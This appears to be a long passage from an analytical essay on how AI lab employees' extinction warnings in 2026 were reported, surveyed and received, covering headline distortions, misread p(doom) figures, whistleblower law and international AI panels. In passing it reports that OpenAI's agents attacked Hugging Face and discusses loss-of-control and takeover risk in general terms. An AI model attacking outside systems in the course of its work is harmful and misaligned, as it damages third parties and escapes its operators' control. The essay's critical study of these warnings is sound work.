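He also told WIRED that his colleagues saw the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". He called this "the consensus" and said such phrases were literal quotations from people at Anthropic. He may well have heard them often, but four months of conversation at one company can't establish a consensus among AI researchers, or even among Anthropic's staff, since people tend to talk most with colleagues who think as they do.

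### The colleagues who stayed

Hubinger supported the claim about private opinion when he told Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc calls Hubinger a serving executive who spoke unprompted, but Hubinger leads a research team and was answering Coxon. He kept his job, so he made no sacrifice comparable to Coxon's. He may have risked some goodwill at Anthropic, but the company has built its reputation partly on being frank about danger.

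His reply contained two claims, and the second is much better evidence than the first, although the first received more attention. He estimated a greater than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. This could be read as advertising, and his job gives him no way of checking it. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Few companies would want to publicize this just before selling shares, and as head of alignment science, he should know whether it is true.

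Marks also supported Coxon, and said he was posting in a personal capacity. He wrote that researchers could not yet align AI reliably and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". This too describes his own field's current abilities, so outsiders have good reason to give it weight.

The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta about how staff had reacted. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Six of the dozen said some workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all, through near-term risks, long-term risks or both.

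These reactions make Coxon's account of his colleagues more credible, because people at several companies described similar private conversations. They are weaker as separate evidence about AI, because the dozen employees had been reading one another's messages and talking about the same incidents, so their opinions weren't fully independent. We also can't tell from a dozen people what share of staff agree, and "all" in the group chat may have meant only the people in that chat.

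Leahy described the new openness as "a bit of a dam break". If he is right, public warnings could rise sharply even if few people have changed their minds, because one person's statement makes it easier for others to speak. But opinions also seem to have changed. In the same report, employees said worry had grown since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the investor Roy Bahat said formerly even-handed researchers were "now sounding terrified". It is hard to tell how much of this fear is new and how much people had previously kept private.

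### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former lab employees and had published 12 of them by the end of September 2026. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledged that members of safety teams were overrepresented. The only participant who had worked at Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who went on to lead Palisade. The series therefore adds almost nothing about opinion at Anthropic, whose staff had prompted most of the public reaction.

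The interviews are more useful for explaining why people stay or leave. Nanda said that he would quit Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both thought the danger was serious, so their decisions to stay or leave don't show how great each thought the risk was.

In a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, participants said their fears were sincere and not marketing. Coxon had said the same in his post. Such denials barely help distinguish sincerity from marketing, because someone who was marketing would make them too. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave a better answer when she invited viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her. This doesn't prove her sincerity either, but she was right to tell viewers to take her pay into account.

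Some participants criticised their employers' arguments. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Irving, who no longer works for a lab, said that companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Executives have an obvious interest in saying that they can slow down only if everyone does. Participants also said that labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. They could observe this directly, and it would help explain why some of their colleagues keep quiet.

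### Skeptics have employers too

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known skeptic among AI's pioneers. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fear of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its model weights for free and stood to lose from rules restricting such releases. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic may profit from them should discount LeCun's reassurance in the same way. If LeCun were only 1.2 times as likely to offer that reassurance when the risk is low as when it is high, hearing it should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 8.5%.

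As with Hubinger, some of LeCun's claims suited his employer better than others. While at Meta, he argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never lead to human-level intelligence. Meta was spending heavily on those models, so he was not simply defending its plans. He left at the end of 2025 and founded a company that develops a different kind of AI. The same argument now helps him attract investors, but he was making it before he founded the company, which suggests that he founded it because of that opinion. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in defence of worried executives, that they were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and it is about as strong.

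Skeptics have spoken from inside labs as well. In 2017 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that science advances at a roughly steady pace even though ever more people and money go into it. He therefore expected bottlenecks to keep a self-improving AI from improving ever faster. More recently Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, signed the pacing letter but wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Khlaaf has left OpenAI but does not share Coxon's alarm.

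An employer matters most when someone asks to be believed because of their position alone. Chollet's essay needs less discounting than a bare probability would, because he gave reasons. Readers can compare his claim about steady progress with what has happened since, whatever they think of Google.

In University College London's survey, company researchers were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much. Disagreement with the warnings may therefore be common in the industry, even if it rarely makes the news. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to resign, so they give reporters little to write about.

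### Are the people closest to a technology the least sure of it?

Sociologists have long noticed that scientific results look more certain to people further from the research. Harry Collins, who studied physicists at work, made this point in *Changing Order* (1985). Outsiders see only the finished paper, not the many choices and failures that the experimenters know lie behind it.

Donald MacKenzie complicated the idea in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who measured missile accuracy had doubts about their measurements. People who were committed to the missile programme but did not do this work had far fewer. Opponents of the programme, who were furthest from the work, were very doubtful. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty at middle distance the certainty trough.

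The alarm of lab staff in 2026 can fit this pattern, even though the people nearest to the technology are making the most dramatic statements. MacKenzie's engineers doubted that their product would perform as its supporters claimed, and Marks and Hubinger have similar doubts about whether anyone can control advanced AI. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If Hubinger's figure is read that way, it fits the theory well. He is less sure of disaster than Soares, who works outside the labs and thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, but he is also less sure of safety than the people who dismiss the risk.

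Other statements fit MacKenzie's pattern badly. Coxon wrote, with no sign of doubt, "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything." Lab staff may be uncertain whether they can control AI but very confident about how powerful it will become. If the pattern held for both questions, we would expect more of them to wonder whether progress will stall.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers in the 1990s. In a 2005 paper on the certainty trough, she argued that the people who build a model are sometimes worse than its users at noticing its faults, partly because they have invested so much in it. She also found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users. That is also hard at AI labs, where researchers use their own models to do research. Working so closely with the models may make researchers more aware of their failures or more impressed by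 their successes.

The theory also assumes that somebody is close to the facts. Missile engineers could examine test flights, but nobody has tested a superintelligence. MacKenzie's work is a good reason to ask lab employees about today's models, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts are too high or too low.

### What whistleblower law protects

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has the most relevant law in the United States. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly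 as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also give staff a way to report anonymously inside the company.

This protection goes further than the older rules that the *Right to Warn* signatories complained about, because an employee can report a danger that breaks no law. But it applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act, but they are not protected for telling a newspaper or posting on X. Other California law protects employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

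The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It allows people to go public in some cases, such as when they have reported a breach and nobody has acted, or when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. However, it does not protect people who warn of a danger that involves no breach. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would protect staff across the country who report serious dangers from AI as well as violations of the law.

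If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, their employees will gain another kind of protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company may not punish workers for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. An employee could use this law if she thought her company had lied to investors about a safety failure, but not if she only thought its product might kill everyone, particularly if the prospectus had already disclosed that risk.

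These laws protect specific reports, made mostly to officials who may keep them confidential. None was written for a statement like Hubinger's, a personal opinion about the future addressed to everyone. An employee with evidence of a particular failure therefore has the strongest legal reasons to take it to a regulator, while colleagues with only a general fear can post it online if their employer tolerates it. Even with better legal protection, the public may keep hearing mostly general fears. AIWI has begun an anonymous survey of how staff at six AI companies raise concerns, and its planned report could give outsiders a better idea of how many concerns they don't hear about.

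## How journalists, politicians and the public read the warnings

Employees who post a general fear on X can't control how other people reword it. Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days, by Fortune's count, and news outlets in many countries reduced it to a headline. Some headlines misstated who had said what, how many people had said it, or how soon disaster might come.

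### One resignation in the headlines

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the main posts at length. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with our lives, and claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger confirmed that they believe this, put his own estimate of the risk above 10% "within the next decade", and said he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. All three said that developers fear a catastrophe, but only Hubinger gave a number and only Coxon accused the companies of recklessness.

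The plural "insiders" in Axios' headline is therefore accurate. Semafor's headline for Chivers' story, "AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'", wrongly uses the plural, because only Coxon made the accusation. The story itself begins with one researcher who quit. Berrien wrote in *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night* that "top AI researchers" at both OpenAI and Anthropic were blowing the whistle on their own companies. Coxon had worked at both, which may explain why Berrien attributed one man's complaint to researchers at two labs.

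The worst distortion is in HotHardware's headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, which merges two people. Coxon quit, but he worked on pretraining. The ten-year period comes from Hubinger, who does work on safety and kept his job. Merging them makes the warning more convincing than it would be from either man, because it seems to come from a safety expert who gave up his job. The article itself keeps the two men separate, so the headline will mislead only people who read no further.

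Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also put both men in one headline, but attributed the estimate to a safety researcher and the accusation to a departing employee. Its first sentence is less careful, because it has Hubinger "reassure" the public that Anthropic is trying its best. In his post, he immediately followed those words by admitting that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

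Writers have reported researchers' deadlines as both later and earlier than they were. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) puts "within a decade" in quotation marks, although Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which was only three or four years away. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Shendruk argues that p(doom) figures lend scientific authority to guesses with no data behind them. That is a reasonable complaint, but her error assigns the same probability to less than half the time, which makes Hubinger's guess much more alarming than it was.

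The choice of verb can also change a claim. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), researchers "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity within a decade. "Acknowledged" implies that the claim is true, while "non-zero" weakens it, since even one in a billion is more than zero. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport went much further in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, whose title turns Hubinger's statement into a threat from the company. Hubinger was giving his personal estimate of a danger he wants to prevent, though one can fairly object to a company building something its own staff think could kill everyone.

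Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) likewise attributed individuals' statements to companies. The headline has some basis, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the pacing letter in July. But Coxon, whom the story quotes, was complaining that the labs themselves were racing.

The next day's news added more famous names. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control and said that "most people could die". Most people dying is not extinction, and Christiano didn't give Coxon's deadline.

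Some retellings did not exaggerate the warning. PBS reported Coxon as saying that "some" people working on AI hold this belief, when he had written "the people building AI". PBS's wording is easier to defend, but it makes him sound more careful than he was. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) promised nine AI experts. An exact number is more useful than "researchers" because readers can see how small it is. Zeteo also says that Coxon's warning prompted the others to speak, so readers shouldn't count them as nine independent warnings. The Bloomberg article that Insider.gr ran in Greek attributed the 10% to one current employee. It said that nobody knows whether AI will kill us, and that the next best answer is "probably not", though the odds are worryingly high.

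These examples show that outlets working from the same few posts could publish quite different claims. The examples weren't chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often reporters make such mistakes.

### The 10% chance that AI "kills us all"

Survey results change in similar ways. In a November 2026 broadcast on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median view among researchers in AI Impacts' survey was that there is about a 10% chance AI "kills us all" if development continues.

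He had the right number for the 2024 survey, though the median had been 5% a year earlier. But AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and people can lose control of their future without dying. A respondent who answers 10% and thinks disempowerment is twice as likely as extinction would put the chance of extinction at about 3%. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to split their answers this way, so nobody can work out the median for extinction alone.

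"Median view" is also misleading because it suggests that researchers share a view, when half of them put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 1% or less, or at 25% or more. Scher could have said about as briefly that half the researchers who replied put that chance at 10% or higher. He works for an organisation that campaigns on this danger, but people with no such stake have made the same mistake.

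VentureBeat reported that respondents to the 2023 survey, as a group, saw "at least a 10% chance" of a terrible outcome, but only about half of them or fewer had said so, depending on the wording of the question. The survey's own paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, mistakenly states that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. Those figures must include people who answered exactly 10%, as a table label in the same paper suggests. If 51.4% had given more than 10% on any of the three questions, the median for that question would have been above 10%, but the highest median was exactly 10%. The distinction matters because 10% is such a common answer. Severin Field's paper on his own survey of experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), then repeated ">10%" when it described AI Impacts' results.

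Time's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's organiser, claims that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research. In AI Impacts' next survey, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, which is broad agreement but not unanimity.

Other writers use a list of famous people instead of the survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives eleven people's figures under "expert estimates", and credits them to Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and Field. The list includes Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Ten of the eleven put the risk at 10% or more, and the median, counting each range at its midpoint, is 20%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People become known for their p(doom) partly because it is startling, so a list of well-known people's estimates will tend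 to run high.

The list also mixes answers to different questions. Its 46% for Christiano is the probability he gave in 2023 that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

Readers who ask a chatbot about the risk may get an answer based on the experts' own estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. He cautions that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect training data, including published polls of experts. Someone who cites chatbots in support of the researchers might therefore be counting the researchers' opinions twice.

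### One believer and one skeptic

TVW's report names one skeptic, LeCun, to balance Scher. LeCun has called the risk of an AI takeover overblown, but TVW quotes him on a different danger, that a few companies will control AI and therefore what people read. Field's paper introduces the disagreement through two extremes: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it near zero.

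Media researchers call it false balance when reporters give both sides equal space even though the evidence or the experts mostly favour one. The best-known study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), analysed 636 climate articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that it is entirely natural, at a time when climate scientists overwhelmingly accepted a human contribution.

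False balance can mislead even people who have the correct figures. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling strong agreement from real division than those who saw only the counts.

Whether one speaker on each side is fair to AI researchers depends on the claim. The table uses AI Impacts' 2024 figures.

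| Claim | Respondents who accepted it | What a one-against-one debate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of extinction or similar is at least 1% | At least 75% | More division than there is |
| AI safety needs more research | 72% | More division than there is |
| The chance of extinction or similar is at least 10% | 51% | Roughly the true division |
| A slower pace of development would be best | 34% | Two camps, when there are three of similar size |

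LeCun is an outlier on the first claim, so a report can fairly contrast him with "the experts" there. On the third claim, about half the field agrees with him, though few would go as low as he does. Pairing him with Yampolskiy also misrepresents researchers, because most hold views far from either man's. A reporter who can quote only two people would describe the field better by quoting one whose estimate is 1% and one whose estimate is 25%.

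### How politicians responded

Senator Bernie Sanders took the danger seriously enough to propose a ban on developing superintelligence in September 2026. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Hajdari (2026) mentions a push in Congress for such a ban that came before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's post did not start this argument.

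Trump's reply is about policy and leaves open whether the warnings are true. It is a serious objection to an American halt that China ignores, but a weaker one to the international agreement that the signatories of the pacing letter wanted to make possible. TVW reports that Trump has also chosen a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies check frontier models before release. His administration therefore evidently accepts that the models could be dangerous in some way, though not necessarily that they could cause extinction. Officials may be thinking mainly of cyberattacks.

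Vice President J. D. Vance had argued along similar lines before the resignation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In an interview with the New York Times that May, he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

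David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same point more bluntly in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The suspicion was still common after Coxon resigned. When the presenter Geoff Bennett raised it in a PBS NewsHour interview, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar agreed that people often voice it. Ramkumar also said that researchers attach probabilities to the scenarios they warn about and are not necessarily calling them likely.

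Asking about motives is sensible when a company requests a particular law, because the law might do what critics fear. But questioning motives is a poor answer to Coxon, who gave up Anthropic shares to speak. It also doesn't address Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. What he stands to gain doesn't affect whether that is true, and a politician who doubts it could ask him and his critics to testify.

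### What polls of the public found

A week after the resignation, from 13 to 15 September, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. The Russian newspaper Kommersant added the three together for its headline, which said that 63% of Americans believe an AI apocalypse is possible. The sum is correct, but the largest of the three groups chose "moderate", and people mean very different things by a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

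Reporters did something similar with the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* led with the nearly 40% who wanted to slow the most advanced AI. Sandle added those who wanted to stop it and led with more than half. Playtech also reported that 48.5% of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected it to be bad, so a headline calling them optimists could have been equally accurate.

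In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. People on the left were more likely to support a pause than people on the right (58% to 44%), but 17% of each group thought destruction was nearly certain.

This poll does not show how much Coxon changed public opinion, because Public First did not ask the same people beforehand. Many Americans were already worried about AI in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a nationally representative survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. Nearly two thirds said the government had done too little to regulate it.

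### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Unlike polls, experiments can show cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign the message each person reads. Most experiments on this question are about climate scientists.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from a report of a recent finding to a call for a specific policy. People rated him as highly credible after five of the posts, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the posts changed people's trust in climate scientists as a group.

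He lost credibility over one policy but not the other, so people seem to have reacted more to what he advocated than to his taking a position at all. An AI researcher may therefore lose no credibility by calling for safety tests but a good deal by calling for a permanent ban. However, the participants read only one post from a stranger, so the study couldn't show how years of campaigning affect someone's reputation.

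Party politics appears to damage trust more. Floyd Zhang (2023) told a randomly chosen group from more than 4,000 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles about vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. The endorsement had little effect on people's opinion of either candidate.

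Another climate experiment more closely resembles the situation of lab employees who warn about AI while building it. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) described a climate researcher who advises people to use less energy, and varied how much energy he used himself. Participants found him less credible, and were less willing to follow his advice, if he had a large carbon footprint. If people judge AI researchers the same way, Coxon's warning should carry more weight with them than Hubinger's. The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger's job is to make AI safer, whereas the climate researcher's energy use was not meant to reduce emissions.

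### Does it help to tell people what experts agree on?

In a 2015 study of 1,104 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. Those participants then gave much higher estimates of how many scientists agree. The team argued that perceived agreement among scientists is a "gateway belief" that leads people to accept climate change, worry about it and support action on it.

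Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values shape their view of science, reanalysed the data in 2017. Although people who read the message had learned a fact about scientists, he found that they did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

A larger experiment supports a modest version of the theory. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary), a moderate effect. It changed their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

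People may also decide who counts as an expert by whether they like that person's conclusion. In an experiment with 1,500 Americans, Kahan and two colleagues (2011) described scientists with impressive credentials and varied the scientists' positions on subjects such as climate change and nuclear waste. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist a trustworthy expert when his position fit their own values. If AI risk becomes as partisan as climate change, a longer list of experts may persuade only people who already agree with them.

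These results don't show what a consensus message about AI would do. Researchers disagree about the size of the risk, so campaigners have no consensus on it to report. Climate messages also had an error that was easy to correct, because the public greatly underestimated how much scientists agree. With AI, the public may make the opposite error. An American who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity would probably become less afraid after learning that half of researchers put the chance at 10% or below.

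### How people react to AI scientists and their warnings

In 2025 a team at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in *PNAS Nexus* that Americans see AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference came mainly from doubts about AI scientists' prudence, since many people thought that AI science was having unintended consequences. A warning from AI scientists could confirm those doubts. People might believe a researcher who says his work is dangerous, and therefore trust him less to do it.

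The skeptics in TVW's report argue that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people worry more about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained greater throughout. This is good evidence that readers can worry about both at once, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of legislators and editors, who have limited time and space and may have to choose.

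These experiments varied the message but not the speaker. To test the effect of the speaker's employer, researchers would show every participant the same AI warning and randomly attribute it to, for example, a professor, a chief executive or an employee who had just resigned.

### A before-and-after study at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how an audience responded to a warning it heard in person. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper together, matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

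The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most.

| What they had heard or read before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
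|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row represents only two people who changed their minds, so it provides almost no evidence about experts. Confidence grew most among audience members who had known little beforehand. The paper treats the audience's growing confidence as a sign that people were revising their beliefs and gaining clarity, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can make newcomers more confident without making them more accurate.

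The study has no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much came from answering the same questions twice or wanting to agree with a speaker they had just met. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results. Respondents were told to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

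The audience also rated its agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed, and 73% of the audience agreed strongly. Afterwards the figures were 96% and 85%. Agreement was lower in less self-selected groups. It was 70% in a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

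Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%. Only 7% did not agree with the sentence, so at least 36% agreed with it while giving an estimate below 40%. A reporter who assumed that the 93% who agreed all expected a catastrophe would have been wrong about more than a third of the audience.

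## Panels and conferences that could speak for the field

Someone who wants to know what climate scientists have established can read the latest assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, instead of interpreting signatures, polls and headlines. Its authors review the published research rather than asking their colleagues what they believe, then state what the research supports and how sure they are. Since 2023 several groups have tried to do something similar for AI, and one researcher has proposed giving part of the job to a conference.

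### How the IPCC reaches its wording

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC's procedure as a model for AI. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. These authors discuss the evidence until they agree, and do not vote. Outside experts and governments review several drafts. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

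IPCC authors must use fixed terms for probabilities. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%, so readers can follow how the evidence has changed. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it said humans were extremely likely to be the main cause. By 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. When the evidence can't support a probability, authors rate the amount of evidence and the level of expert agreement, so the IPCC can publish "low agreement" as a finding.

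Finally, government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence, but they can't always stop delegates from leaving something out. In 2014 delegates removed one summary's figures on emissions by country income group, though they stayed in the full report.

### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. It began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the science. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and describes how it was produced.

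1. A team of just over 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, drafted the text.
2. Specialists in each subject reviewed the early drafts.
3. Three groups reviewed a combined draft: advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society.
4. The writers considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

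Governments therefore nominate some of the reviewers but not the authors, and they do not approve the text. The description of the process does not state who chose the authors, which matters because they have a lot of discretion. Bommasani, a member of the writing group, notes that the 2025 edition did not require its sources to be peer reviewed and relied on the authors to pick good ones. Requiring peer review would have been impractical in a field that publishes so much in preprints and company documents.

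The report describes ways of managing risk, such as testing models before release, and what is known about how well they work, but it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to harm.

Journalists can easily attribute the report to "more than 100 experts" because that many contributed, but only about a third of them wrote it. The government nominees gave only technical feedback. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular writer or adviser. The only belief the introduction attributes to all the contributors is that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI.

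The most disputed risk in the report is "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The summary states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but that they "are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation". The claim about current systems is unqualified, while the claim about improvement comes without a probability or a date. Hubinger and Coxon, who have each said that today's models pose little or no risk of extinction, could accept both claims, and so could many skeptics. This agreement between people who are usually quoted against each other gets much less attention than their forecasts.

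The summary of the 2025 edition also described how experts disagreed about the chance of loss of control within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 summary leaves this out, although it includes a sentence on how economists disagree about jobs. A minister who reads only that summary won't learn how divided researchers are about loss of control.

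### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' FAQ, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against. The members include machine-learning researchers, a physicist and a specialist in children's rights, and no more than two come from any one country. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

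Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not need anyone's approval for its findings. It cannot prescribe policy, and it covers only non-military uses of AI, so it could not take up RAND's question about AI and nuclear weapons.

The panel that wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) first met in March 2026 and finished the report about three months later, after one three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. A disclaimer in the report calls the content a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It also calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

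Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They slightly misquote the disclaimer, turning it into a statement that no member endorses every point, but their objection is sound. Forty people from such different fields must have disagreed about something important, and a reader can't tell what it was. As with the geneticists' report on radiation, the members could have jointly accepted the text without each of them believing it. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain what it does with minority views. The panel had very little time, only three months, to produce a first report, but listing the points in dispute would not have taken long.

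Critics also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, yet uses such tests as evidence of what AI can do. The criticism is fair, though outsiders often have no other evidence about the newest models.

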